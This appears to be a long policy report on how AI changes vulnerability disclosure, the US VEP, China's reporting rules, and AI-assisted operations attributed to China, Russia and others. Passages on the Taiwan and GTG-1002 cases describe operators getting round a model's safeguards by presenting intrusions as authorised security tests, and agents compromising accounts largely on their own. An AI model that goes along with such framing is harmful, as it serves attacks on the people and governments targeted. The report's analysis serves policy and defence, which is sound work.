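Google's data suggest that attackers are taking advantage of this. Its researchers recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11. Subtracting those from the monthly totals leaves roughly 2.6 already disclosed flaws a month in 2025 and 6.6 in 2026, so known flaws account for more of the growth. A defensive AI agent found one of these known flaws in a BeyondTrust remote-access product, and a group of attackers was using it within four days of its public disclosure.

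Officials therefore have to weigh the risk to customers who are slow to patch against the risk of keeping the flaw secret. Suppose the agency discloses the flaw in the login device that 40,000 organisations use, and 8,000 of them fail to install the patch before attackers reach them. If the agency instead keeps the flaw secret for a year, and anyone who rediscovers it attacks all 40,000, RAND's rate gives an expected 2,280 exposed organisations, so secrecy is safer for the public that year. If AI makes the hazard of rediscovery ten times higher, the expected number rises to about 18,000, and disclosure is clearly better. Disclosure becomes the safer choice once AI has multiplied the hazard by about four.

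The example understates the harm of secrecy, because the flaw will probably come out eventually and the slow 8,000 will then face the same race to patch. The result also depends on how many customers patch. If half of them never did, disclosure would expose 20,000 organisations, and secrecy would look slightly better even with the tenfold hazard. Officials who want to disclose more flaws therefore have a strong interest in getting them patched, and an agency has a better case for keeping a flaw secret when nobody maintains the product.

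### Will agencies run out of flaws?

The cryptographer Matthew Green argues that agencies could lose much of their ability to hack. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) summarises his argument that technology companies that continuously search their own products with AI may fix flaws before anyone can turn them into exploits. Green expects major software to start running out of remotely exploitable flaws within about two years.

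He worries that governments without working hacking tools would again demand "backdoors", or built-in access to everybody's phones, and that foreign spies would look for them too. SC Media's *Cryptography expert* reports that other experts are divided. Some agree that flaws could become scarce, while others think AI will help researchers find more complex ones, or that new protections built into devices are a bigger obstacle than AI.

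The Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* forecasts the opposite, that AI will make it much cheaper and quicker for private firms that sell surveillance tools to restock their exploits. These firms topped Google's list of groups exploiting zero-days in 2025, ahead of states such as China. They already keep several exploits in reserve and switch to another when a patch closes one. State agencies with skilled staff and early access to models should be able to use AI to restock in the same way.

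Suppose an agency wants 50 working flaws at all times. At RAND's rate of independent rediscovery, it has to find about three replacements a year. If that rate rose tenfold, it would have to find about 29, which would be no harder than before if AI also made its own researchers ten times as productive. The stockpile would stay the same size, but each flaw would last a tenth as long, and outsiders would independently find ten times as many of the agency's flaws each year. The public would benefit if those outsiders were mostly software makers, but would be considerably worse off if they were mostly criminals.

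So far the count of exploited zero-days is rising, which fits the Atlantic Council's forecast better than Green's, although better detection could explain part of the rise. Each forecast may be right about different products. Apple and Google can afford to search their phone systems constantly, and the code changes slowly enough for the searches to catch up. Makers of cheap routers and old industrial equipment can't keep up, and developers everywhere are using AI to write new code with new flaws. Agencies that lose access to phones may move to those weaker products, which small utilities and clinics also use.

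Defenders of secrecy can use the Atlantic Council's forecast to argue that agencies will cope with losing flaws more often. But if flaws are easy to replace, agencies also have less reason to keep any particular one. Under the VEP, officials must consider whether an agency could get the same result another way, and an agency that can find a new way in next week gives up little by disclosing this one. By contrast, an agency with only two ways into a foreign phone network will fight hard to keep both. Even an agency that finds many flaws may have no substitute for one in a particular ministry's login device.

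Agencies could also behave differently if flaws stay usable for less time. An operator who expects a flaw to last seven years can wait for an important target, but one who expects it to last a few months has a reason to use it early, perhaps on more targets, to install access that will survive the patch. That would make it harder to follow rules, such as the British ones, that call for precise and calibrated operations.

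### Proposals to change the process

Healey and Daniel called for changes in September and wrote of moving "beyond" the VEP, a process in which Daniel once had a role. They acknowledge that it began partly because the NSA itself wanted to disclose some flaws it considered too dangerous to keep.

Two months earlier, Healey (2026) had predicted in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* a return to the years when widespread vulnerabilities, rather than stealthy intrusions, caused most incidents. In January 2003, the investment bank where he worked cut itself off from the internet for a week because of SQL Slammer, a program that spread by itself through a flaw in database software. If he is right, the riskiest flaws to keep secret are those in widely used software, such as the one WannaCry exploited.

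The VEP would have difficulty handling a large volume of AI-found flaws. The government disclosed 39 flaws through it in fiscal year 2023. If AI led agencies to submit 10,000 a year, each member of the review board would receive nearly 200 cases a week and have five business days to answer each one. If members disputed one case in ten, more than 80 would reach each monthly meeting. Disclosing most AI-found flaws automatically, and reviewing only the few that an agency asks to keep secret, would reduce that load, but it would also send thousands more reports to software makers who already have a backlog.

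The yearly review of retained flaws looks even harder to defend. If the rate of rediscovery rose tenfold, outsiders would find about 44 percent of the flaws before their first review. Reviews every three months would cut that to about 14 percent. But reviews take up the time of the same experts who look for flaws, and frequent reviews don't help if the second finder leaves no trace.

Judging flaws one at a time also becomes riskier, because models can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Mythos Preview, working by itself, linked several Linux vulnerabilities into an attack that would take someone from ordinary user access to complete control of a machine. A board might keep a flaw secret because it seems harmless alone, without knowing that a criminal already has the other flaws needed for a serious attack. Rapid7, an American security company,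 wants vulnerability records to include this chaining risk and to show when an AI has demonstrated that a flaw is exploitable. It also calls for an update to the VEP.

Other reformers start with repair. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cyber adviser, calls for coordinated patching by governments, software makers and infrastructure operators, and sustained investment in automated repair. Her abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, also notes the growing tension between offensive and defensive interests. Luta Security compared a disclosure programme without the internal capacity to handle reports to an organism without a digestive system. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposed four structural changes to the CVE system after the US standards institute asked for ideas in August.

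Provos (2026), who has worked on vulnerabilities for thirty years, doubts in *The Day After the Zero-Days* that faster patching can ever catch up with AI. He would rather redesign software so that whole classes of bug no longer matter. This would do more for the public than any change to the VEP, and agencies would lose more of the flaws they could exploit, since a redesign can remove flaws that nobody has found yet. But it takes years, and most old equipment would not benefit.

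These proposals partly depend on one another. Disclosing more flaws gives attackers useful information unless repairs also increase, and extra repair work won't fix the flaws that agencies still keep secret. The case for shorter reviews is the strongest, because they need no new capacity outside the government and would be justified even if AI has only tripled the rate at which outsiders find kept flaws. At that rate, outsiders would find about one in six within a year.

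### Can the NSA use what companies find?

The VEP dates from a time when agencies found or bought most of the flaws they wanted. Companies with frontier models now find flaws in bulk, and some of those flaws reach the software's maker through the government. *IC Technology & Surveillance* (2026), an anonymous digest of intelligence news, reports that Morgan Adamski, a former senior NSA official, responded to Mythos Preview in April by warning of a coming debate over whether to disclose such flaws or keep them for offensive use. Whether the VEP applies depends on who found the flaw and whom they told.

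If Anthropic finds a flaw and reports it straight to the maker, the process does not apply, because the flaw then counts as publicly known.

If the NSA finds a flaw by running Mythos itself, the normal rules should apply, because the charter makes no exception for flaws found with AI. CPO Magazine mentions reports that the NSA and CISA have used Mythos to look for weaknesses in government code and networks. Much of that code is commercial or open-source software that foreign governments also use, so a defensive search can find a flaw with offensive value. The AI supplier's terms could complicate matters by requiring the agency to tell the software's maker about a flaw or by restricting whom it may tell.

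Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for AI-found flaws, is the difficult case. The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* reports that Anthropic agreed to join it. Officials plan to use the clearinghouse to find flaws with Mythos and other closed models, and want a shared review before anyone discloses or patches them, according to The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*. During that review, officials may know about a flaw that the software's maker does not. The law firm Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) lists the director of the NSA and the Secretary of Defense among the officials who make up the clearinghouse.

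Such a flaw would probably be exempt from VEP review under the exemption for quick disclosure. If the NSA wanted to keep the flaw secret, the exemption would no longer apply and the agency should have to submit it for review. That is the natural reading of the charter, but nothing in the public description of Gold Eagle confirms it.

A larger gap opens after Gold Eagle tells the maker about a flaw. The flaw then counts as publicly known, so the VEP no longer covers it, although the patch may be weeks away and customers may take months to install it. During that time, the NSA could use the flaw against a foreign network without asking the review board, though it would still need the usual authority for the operation. Criminals exploit newly disclosed flaws in the same way, and an agency that saw the reports before publication would have a head start on those criminals.

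There is no public evidence that the NSA has done this, and the White House describes Gold Eagle as a service for defenders. One could also argue that using a flaw briefly does the public little harm, as long as the agency doesn't delay the patch. But companies share flaws voluntarily, and a single credible report of offensive use could persuade them to stop. Moussouris told Geller that researchers and software makers have spent decades building trust with the people who coordinate disclosure, and that the Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle, has no such relationships.

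The conflict of interest would be greatest if a company submitted a flaw that the NSA already held. The agency would have a reason to want the report handled slowly, because a patch would close its own access. It would also learn from the report that the flaw was no longer secret. By counting such matches, the NSA could measure how often AI users rediscover flaws in a real stockpile, which neither of the 2017 studies could do. It could give that number to the review board and, in the classified annual report on the process, to Congress without revealing any of the flaws.

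## What do China's and Russia's policies and operations show?

Chinese law requires companies to tell the government about flaws in their products, whereas American companies can choose whether to tell theirs. This duty is one of the best-documented parts of Chinese cyber policy because it is set out in a published regulation. Much of the other evidence is less direct. Chinese military scholars write openly about AI in war, but their articles show what officers debate, not what commanders have ordered. Foreign governments and companies blame operations on China or Russia but seldom publish enough for others to check who was responsible, and both countries routinely deny the accusations.

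### China's 48-hour rule

In July 2021 China's internet regulator, industry ministry and police ministry issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which took effect that September. The regulations cover companies that supply hardware or software in China, organisations that run networks there, and people who look for security flaws.

Suppose an engineer at a Chinese company that makes office login devices discovers that a stranger can skip the password check. The company must start verifying and fixing the flaw at once. If the flaw is in another supplier's component, the company must alert that supplier too. Within 48 hours of learning of the flaw, it must also send a report to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), giving the product and version, the technical nature of the flaw, the harm it could do and how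 widely that harm could spread. The ministry will therefore usually know about the flaw while every customer is still exposed.

MIIT then passes the report to a centre under the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and to CNCERT/CC, the national team that coordinates responses to cyber incidents. The published rules do not mention the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. But *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that CNCERT/CC shares reports with technical partners, including the Beijing office of an MSS bureau.

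The rules do not require independent researchers to report flaws to MIIT, and only encourage them to tell the maker. But researchers must consult the maker and the authorities before publishing a flaw that has no patch, and they may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation except the maker. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in an American router can therefore tell the manufacturer but not CISA.

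#### Do the reports supply hackers?

The main statistical evidence comes from Microsoft, which reported in 2022 that Chinese groups had used more zero-days in the first full year of the rules and judged that the rules were a likely reason. In 2018 a Chinese researcher won the top prize at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest in Chengdu, with an exploit for the iPhone. MIT Technology Review later reported that attackers had used almost the same exploit to spy on Uyghurs before Apple patched the flaw. This case predates the rules by three years, but it makes it more plausible that a flaw reported in good faith could end up with an intelligence service.

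However, nobody has publicly traced a flaw from MIIT's platform to an attack. Chinese groups could have found more zero-days for other reasons, such as the growth of private contractors or the government's 2018 decision to keep Chinese researchers out of foreign hacking contests. A reported flaw is also a poor basis for a long operation, because the maker is already working on a patch. And governments have defensive reasons to want early reports. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets a shorter limit of 24 hours, though only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

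In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, complaining that the company had not promptly told it about a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software. An Alibaba employee had reported the flaw to the American foundation that maintains Log4j, which is normal practice for coordinated disclosure, and Alibaba had not made the software. The suspension gave every Chinese technology company a reason to report flaws to the ministry quickly, but it is not evidence of what the ministry does with the reports.

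The route by which reported flaws reach the MSS is well documented, but the claim that hackers benefit from it is plausible but unproven. China does not appear to have published an equivalent of the American VEP, so there is no stated test that an agency must meet before it exploits a reported flaw.

#### What more discovery would add

AI could make the platform much more valuable to an intelligence service, depending on how quickly companies repair what they report. If makers report λ flaws a month and need T months on average to patch each one, the number of reported but unpatched flaws at any time is:

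N = λ × T

If companies report 100 serious flaws a month and take two months to patch each one, the ministry's files contain about 200 usable flaws. Under the same rule, if AI raised the number of reports to 1,000 a month and the extra work stretched repairs to four months, the files would contain about 4,000. If AI also wrote the patches and cut repair time to six days, the number would fall back to about 200.

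The duty also covers flaws that a company learns about from others. If an American company uses Claude Mythos Preview to find a flaw in a Chinese router and reports it to the manufacturer, the manufacturer must tell MIIT within two days. The American company would thus contribute to the Chinese platform, though keeping quiet would leave the router's owners exposed. It is less clear how far the duty binds the headquarters of a foreign company that has a Chinese subsidiary.

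### What Chinese military writers mean by "intelligentised" warfare

China's official texts say little about AI in cyber operations. The 2019 defence white paper says that war is becoming "informatised", or dependent on networks and shared data, and that "intelligent" warfare is approaching. It describes the aim of China's military work in cyberspace as defensive. In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress that China would speed up development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, supports the use of AI to protect networks. None of these texts says whether forces may use AI agents to attack a foreign network, or who would have to approve it.

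Scholars in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) usually define "intelligentised" warfare as fighting with AI-enabled weapons and methods in every domain at once, including cyberspace and the "cognitive" domain of perception and decision-making. It differs from informatised warfare, in which networks bring data to people who interpret it and decide, because software does much of the interpreting and planning. The advantage then goes to the side whose systems assess the situation and act first. Some PLA authors expect combat to become too fast for people to direct each action.

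This idea gives cyber operations two roles. An army can use AI to search for flaws, adapt its attacks and respond to intrusions without waiting for an analyst. It can also attack the data and models that the enemy's AI depends on, for example by feeding a system false information so that its assessments are wrong. The second role depends less on how well frontier models can hack, and it would matter even if those models stopped improving.

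Chinese military writing also treats espionage and attack as closely connected. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, explained that network reconnaissance and attack use much the same techniques, so forces can switch quickly from one to the other. The leaked American directive PPD-20 allowed for the same overlap. The textbook is meant for teaching and is not binding on any unit.

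Other evidence shows that the interest in automation is practical. After the Pentagon's research agency held a contest in 2016 in which programs found and patched flaws without human help, China began holding similar contests, and military institutions took part. *Robot Hacking Games* (2021), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes them. CSET researchers also examined nearly 350 AI-related contracts that the PLA and state defence companies awarded in 2020 and found purchases for information and electronic warfare, though autonomous vehicles were a larger category. This evidence predates frontier models that can carry out a long intrusion, so it shows early intent but not present capability.

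PLA authors also have doubts. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts and found widespread worry about poor data, weak networks, unreliable systems and AI's own vulnerability to cyber attack. Read alone, the confident articles about machine-speed war make the PLA seem more united, and probably further ahead, than it is.

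#### The 2024 reorganisation

On 19 April 2024 China's Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, dissolved the Strategic Support Force. That force had combined most of the military's space, cyber and electronic warfare units since the end of 2015. The Aerospace Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Information Support Force replaced it, and all three answer directly to the commission.

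The defence ministry described the Cyberspace Force as defensive, saying it would guard China's "border" in cyberspace, detect and counter intrusions, and protect China's sovereignty over its own networks. Foreign analysts believe it also inherited the old force's espionage and attack units. The Information Support Force builds and runs the networks and data links that the rest of the military uses. AI for planning or targeting needs such links, so the Information Support Force may matter more to intelligentised warfare than the Cyberspace Force.

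China's 2024 military reorganisation more clearly separated the force that runs military networks from the force that operates against foreign ones. It also removed a layer of command. The official announcements do not explain what either force may do with AI agents.

### How Chinese experts read American policy

Chinese scholars followed the American documents of June 2026 closely. On 24 June, Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) examined Trump's executive order on frontier models and NSPM-11, his memorandum on military and intelligence AI. The analysis is expert comment, not a statement of Chinese policy. It draws heavily on American news reports and analysts, so it is useful for its interpretation.

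The article argues that Washington still put innovation first and had not moved from deregulation to regulation, but that it wanted to see what frontier models could do, coordinate their development and control their deployment. In this reading, the order's "trusted partners" scheme goes beyond safety by letting national security officials influence when a powerful model becomes available and to whom. Fudan University's analysis predicts that access will depend increasingly on a company's or country's relationship with Washington, and that AI will spread in blocs as a result.

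On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that export controls would apply to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 everywhere outside the United States, and to foreigners inside it. The department reportedly feared that military or intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Anthropic switched off access to them worldwide while it negotiated. Washington later lifted the controls, but a Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that China might lose access to American models suddenly and needed its own.

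The article cites reports that the NSA kept using Mythos Preview after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and attributes this to the model's value in finding flaws for cyber operations. It argues that NSPM-11 is contradictory because it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows waivers where national security requires them. The article interprets this as a sign of how much the security agencies want the capability.

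They also warn that when one country speeds up its military and intelligence use of AI, others are likely to adjust, and that rivals know little about how much autonomy the other side gives its systems. They do not say how China should adjust. Chinese diplomats have spoken in more general terms. In December 2026, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that AI "has a profound impact on cybersecurity" and called for new international rules, according to *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* in The Straits Times.

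### The August 2026 case in Taiwan

Anthropic's 2025 report on the GTG-1002 campaign described people giving an AI agent directions at a few main points in an intrusion. In August 2026, Dream, an Israeli security company, reported an operation in which AI agents seemed to do more on their own. News outlets quickly called it the first autonomous attack on a government, although Dream's claim was narrower.

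Dream published its findings in a blog post on 12 August, after briefing the Financial Times, which reported them first. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, the company called the attack "near-autonomous" and stressed how much skilled work had gone into building the system. A Tom's Hardware headline called it "end-to-end autonomous". Dream did not name the victim, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan, citing a person with knowledge of the incident.

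The evidence came from an online archive of 1,395 files that Dream found while tracking hackers. The operators built their system from Hermes and OpenClaw, two free programs that let a language model carry out long tasks. Dream could not tell which model they used. The operators got around the model's safeguards by presenting the work as an authorised security test, as the GTG-1002 operators had done.

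Up to eight agents worked in parallel for four days in early July. The system mapped 21 government systems, ranked possible ways in by the available evidence, and updated the ranking as results came back. If an attempt failed, it could assign another agent to search the internet for an alternative. It compromised at least 85 user accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records. It then scanned government suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses. Scanning is a much smaller achievement than breaking in, so the mention of a nuclear agency makes the result sound more serious than it was.

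Taiwan's government confirmed part of the account a day later. Its digital ministry said it had detected attacks on government agencies in July that came from overseas and combined manual hacking with AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). The ministry said it had determined the source but did not disclose it. Its description of a mixed operation is hard to reconcile with claims of full autonomy. Cris Thomas, a security researcher, similarly noted that "somebody had to choose who to attack", according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*.

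The evidence linking the attack to China is weaker than the evidence that it took place. Dream cited internal messages in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and judged it highly probable that the operator had a Chinese connection. It did not name a group or state. Simplified Chinese is also used in Singapore and by many private hackers. Dream refused to share its data with Reuters, so outsiders cannot check the messages or the attack's degree of autonomy. China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Beijing does not appear to have issued a denial in this case.

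A smaller case from the same summer shows why an attacker's language is weak evidence of state direction. In July researchers at the American security company Palo Alto Networks described a Chinese-speaking man in Zhuhai who connected Hermes to a DeepSeek model and aimed it at systems in three countries, including China. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* lists seven flaws that the agent selected. The agent tried to exploit three of them by itself and failed each time. The man obtained data from one target manually. A state agency would be unlikely to target its own country's systems in this way, and the researchers called him an opportunist.

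Hunt.io, another security company, reported a larger campaign that it found in June. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes 13 servers in Hong Kong holding attack code, operators' logs and victims' source code. The operators used Claude Code and a DeepSeek model to rework exploits, work out ways around defences and write fake login pages. They broke into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and attacked companies in Taiwan. The targets look more like those of an intelligence operation, but the operators also stole administrators' passwords through a payment platform, which could equally point to criminals or to contractors working for themselves on the side.

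### ARTEX

The strongest attributions to state groups concern ARTEX, a program that a user called Autumn-27 published on GitHub in July 2026 as a free tool for testing network security. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. In November the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership and began selling a professional version. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) notes that Microsoft does not link the company to any attack.

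Microsoft found that a group it calls Storm-0940, which it considers aligned with the Chinese state, was using ARTEX by September, about two months after its release. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* reports that the group tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. Most of the attempts failed, but Microsoft said the group gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations", in several cases less than three hours after first targeting them. Microsoft also blamed the group for breaking into a backup service run by ConnectWise, an American software company. ConnectWise agreed that a China-aligned group appeared to be responsible, though it based this partly on intelligence from Microsoft.

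Volume accounts for some of this. Between 10 and 14 October, the group's machines recorded more than 151,000 failed logins against 327 accounts, or about 460 each. Microsoft saw no new attack techniques in ARTEX, which automates ordinary testing tools. Organisations with good login protection could therefore resist much of the campaign without AI of their own.

By late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) listed six groups that had abused the tool. They included two North Korean groups and Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that the US government blames for breaking into at least eight American telephone companies. Microsoft is well placed to detect this activity because it sees a great deal of the world's login traffic, but it gives outsiders much less opportunity to check which groups were responsible.

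ARTEX is noisy, and Britain's NCSC said in November that such tools "trade stealth for speed". In one ARTEX case, an agent went from searching public code for leaked credentials to copying data from a protected store in five minutes. Spies who finish that quickly may not care if an analyst notices an hour later. The groups may also use ARTEX for easy targets and keep quieter methods for the rest. In either case, defenders would have less reason to be reassured by the noisiness of AI-run attacks, as they were earlier in the year.

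#### The breaches of American agencies

On 4 December the New York Times reported that American officials suspected China-linked hackers of using ARTEX to enter government systems. The reported breaches affected the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* separately describes a breach of an unclassified CIA system for analysing open sources. A US official told the Associated Press that no classified information was involved in that breach.

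This attribution comes from unnamed officials, and public documents do not yet support it. The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November but did not connect the tool to the agency breaches or blame China for them. By then researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Because the tool has so many users, including criminals and North Koreans, its presence in an intrusion is almost no help in identifying who was behind it. The officials may have better evidence they have not released.

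The embassy spokesperson, Liu Chang, denied the accusation, saying that China opposes hacking and that others use cyber security to smear it. President Trump hardly disputed or condemned the activity. He told Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us," a remark also reported in Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*. He added that he thought the Americans were better at it.

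None of these cases connects AI agents to a published Chinese doctrine. Western governments have tied Salt Typhoon to Chinese companies that serve both the MSS and the PLA, so its activity cannot show how the Cyberspace Force plans to fight. The operators also relied on public tools, some of them American. This could mean that China has no better system of its own, or that it keeps a better one for targets where nobody has found it yet, but the public record does not show which.

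### Russia

Russian official doctrine treats hacking as part of a wider contest over information, which Russian writers call "information confrontation". The armed forces' 2011 statement of views on the "information space" covers both damage to an opponent's computer systems and psychological pressure on its population. The Information Security Doctrine of 2016 presents Russia as the defender in this contest. The national AI strategy, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, deals mostly with research, skills and the economy. None of these public documents sets rules for AI in offensive cyber operations.

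The documented Russian uses of AI are modest. In Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), the company and OpenAI described how Forest Blizzard, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, asked language models about satellite communications and radar imaging and got help with simple scripts. The subjects may have been useful for the war in Ukraine, but the group used the models for ordinary research and coding help.

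In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware, known as LAMEHUG, that sent written requests to a language model during an attack and ran the commands that came back. The team attributed it to the same group with moderate confidence. The malware used Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers belonging to the American company Hugging Face. The requests were fixed in advance and covered routine tasks such as collecting information about the infected machine. The developers could have written those commands directly into the malware, so the case looks more like an experiment than a gain in capability.

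This is too little evidence to compare Russia with China. Russian services may use AI agents less, hide them better or run open-weight models on their own machines, where no AI company can monitor them. Much of the public record on both countries comes from American companies that spotted misuse of their products, so an operator who avoids those products often won't appear in it.

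## How do Britain and other US allies define the role of AI in cyber operations?

Britain and Japan publish more than China or Russia about how they want AI to defend their networks, but not much more about how they might use it to attack. British ministers have funded AI agents that find and fix flaws, but officials have publicly discussed offence only in a few sentences in a defence announcement and a lecture. Japan now lets its police and armed forces disable servers abroad, and has separately urged infrastructure companies to defend themselves with AI. Both countries rely on American models, and in 2026 they learned how quickly the US government could withhold them.

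### The British defence review

On 29 May 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced two projects from its coming defence review. It would build a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027, at a cost of more than £1 billion, and set up a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command under General Sir Jim Hockenhull. In a press release reproduced in Joint Forces News' *UK Cyber and Electromagnetic Command to be Established* (2025), the ministry promised that British forces would find and destroy targets faster than ever. The Independent's *New command will counter ‘continual and intensifying’ cyber warfare, says Healey* reports the ministry's example, in which a sensor on a ship or in space identifies a threat and an F-35 aircraft, a drone or an offensive cyber operation disables it.

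In the example, a cyber attack is one of several weapons a commander can pick at short notice. This is hard to achieve because a cyber operation usually needs access obtained in advance, whereas a pilot can hit a target that nobody knew about an hour ago. Britain would need either a stock of access to likely targets or AI that can find a way in within minutes. The ministry did not explain in its announcement which it had in mind. SecurityWeek's *The UK Brings Cyberwarfare Out of the Closet* describes the review as a plan to integrate offensive and defensive capabilities through more use of cyber, AI and digital warfare, but this general direction does not include a rule about what an AI agent may do.

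According to RUSI's *Cyber and the Strategic Defence Review*, the review tells the new command to streamline cyber work elsewhere in the armed forces and explicitly rules out the command carrying out attacks itself. The Elcano Royal Institute's *The UK Strategic Defence Review (SDR), cyber and British warfare* explains that the military had "pockets of excellence" that risked achieving less separately than they could together.

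The National Cyber Force, which the ministry shares with the intelligence agencies, remains responsible for offensive operations. The ministry is building a network that may generate requests for cyber attacks, but it only partly controls the force that would have to carry them out. The force does not appear to have published anything about AI agents since it set out its principles in 2023. Those principles still require operations to be precise and calibrated, whether a person or a program chooses the next step.

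### An action plan still to come

The National Cyber Action Plan should eventually show how the government wants to connect attack and defence. Ministers first promised it as a cyber strategy, due by the end of 2025. They were about to publish it in July 2026 when Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister, and they later missed a mid-November target. *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reported on 26 November that officials were aiming for 9 December. The similarly named *Government Cyber Action Plan*, published in January 2026, covers only the security of public services.

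Until the plan is published, the best guide to it is the lecture the NCSC's Richard Horne gave in June. He divided cyberspace into three parts. The "near space" covers the defence of individual organisations, and the "mid space" covers the cloud, telephone and other infrastructure they share, most of it privately owned. The "far space" covers offensive action against adversaries. People familiar with the plan told Martin they expected this division to shape it.

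Horne also said that the NCSC was working towards a National Cyber Defence Capability. It would "join up intelligence and actions" across all three spaces "in real time", in what he called "an agentic AI world", according to The Record's *Launch of UK's National Cyber Action Plan delayed amid Labour leadership crisis*. A few weeks earlier, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, had described a blueprint for a capability that would "hardwire cutting-edge agentic AI into machine speed cyber defense", SecurityWeek reported.

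Suppose an AI agent on a hospital's network detects commands from an unfamiliar server. The hospital blocks the server, a telephone company cuts it off from other British customers, and the National Cyber Force disables it. Keast-Butler spoke only of defence. Horne's description would cover all three actions, although he did not say that AI would start or carry out the third.

The first two actions can take seconds, but a British offensive operation needs legal authorisation and several stages of approval. To attack in near real time, the force would need advance approval for whole classes of action. American presidents have been able to delegate in this way since 2018. There is no public evidence that British ministers have done so, and two speeches are weak evidence of what ministers intend.

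### What the British money is for

British spending on AI agents is easier to trace. Martin lists four sums from the October 2026 budget:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120 million over four years | Research and model tests |
| A new centre at the NCSC | £70 million | Hunting for flaws with AI |
| Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | AI agents that find and fix weaknesses in government and critical infrastructure |
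| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Threats from AI agents acting autonomously |

All four are defensive. The second and third together make up the £130 million for AI cyber defence that Stan (2026) reported in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*. The list provides little evidence about offence either way, because governments seldom itemise the budgets of secret services.

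Cyber Shield is a five-year programme in which the NCSC supplies a platform and data while companies build the defensive tools, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The trade group's summary also describes Project DROMOS, which uses frontier models to search government code and found hundreds of potential problems during its pilot. An agent that fixes a weakness has to change a working network, so Cyber Shield, like the US Army's Project Griffin, raises the question of which changes need a person's approval. The public descriptions of the British programme do not specify which ones will.

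The government's main evidence that the approach works is a pair of trials. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) claims in its headline points that officials "identified and addressed over 1,000 vulnerabilities", but further down it calls them "potential" vulnerabilities. A Bloomberg story from the same day, carried by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, mentions only that the trials identified them and that officials were trying to patch faster. The number is good evidence that models can search government systems on a large scale, but weaker evidence of how many dangerous vulnerabilities officials fixed.

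Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced an extension of the trials on 12 October. An OpenAI agent had recently breached an Australian government system, and he thought a breach of British defences "likely, if not inevitable", according to The Free Press Journal's *British Indian AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Warns Of ‘Inevitable’ Cyber Breach* (2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that he had offered no timetable, new regulatory powers or obligations on AI developers. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes her complaint that ministers would only "consider" or "explore" most of the measures. Her criticism is fair on regulation, but the trials and the budget that followed two weeks later were more concrete.

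### How AISI's tests reach ministers

Unlike most governments, Britain's has a technical judgement of frontier models that does not come from the companies selling them, because AISI provides one. In an open letter to business leaders, ministers described the results as an "independently verified, robust assessment of current capabilities". Narayan (2026) writes in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute has more than a hundred technical experts.

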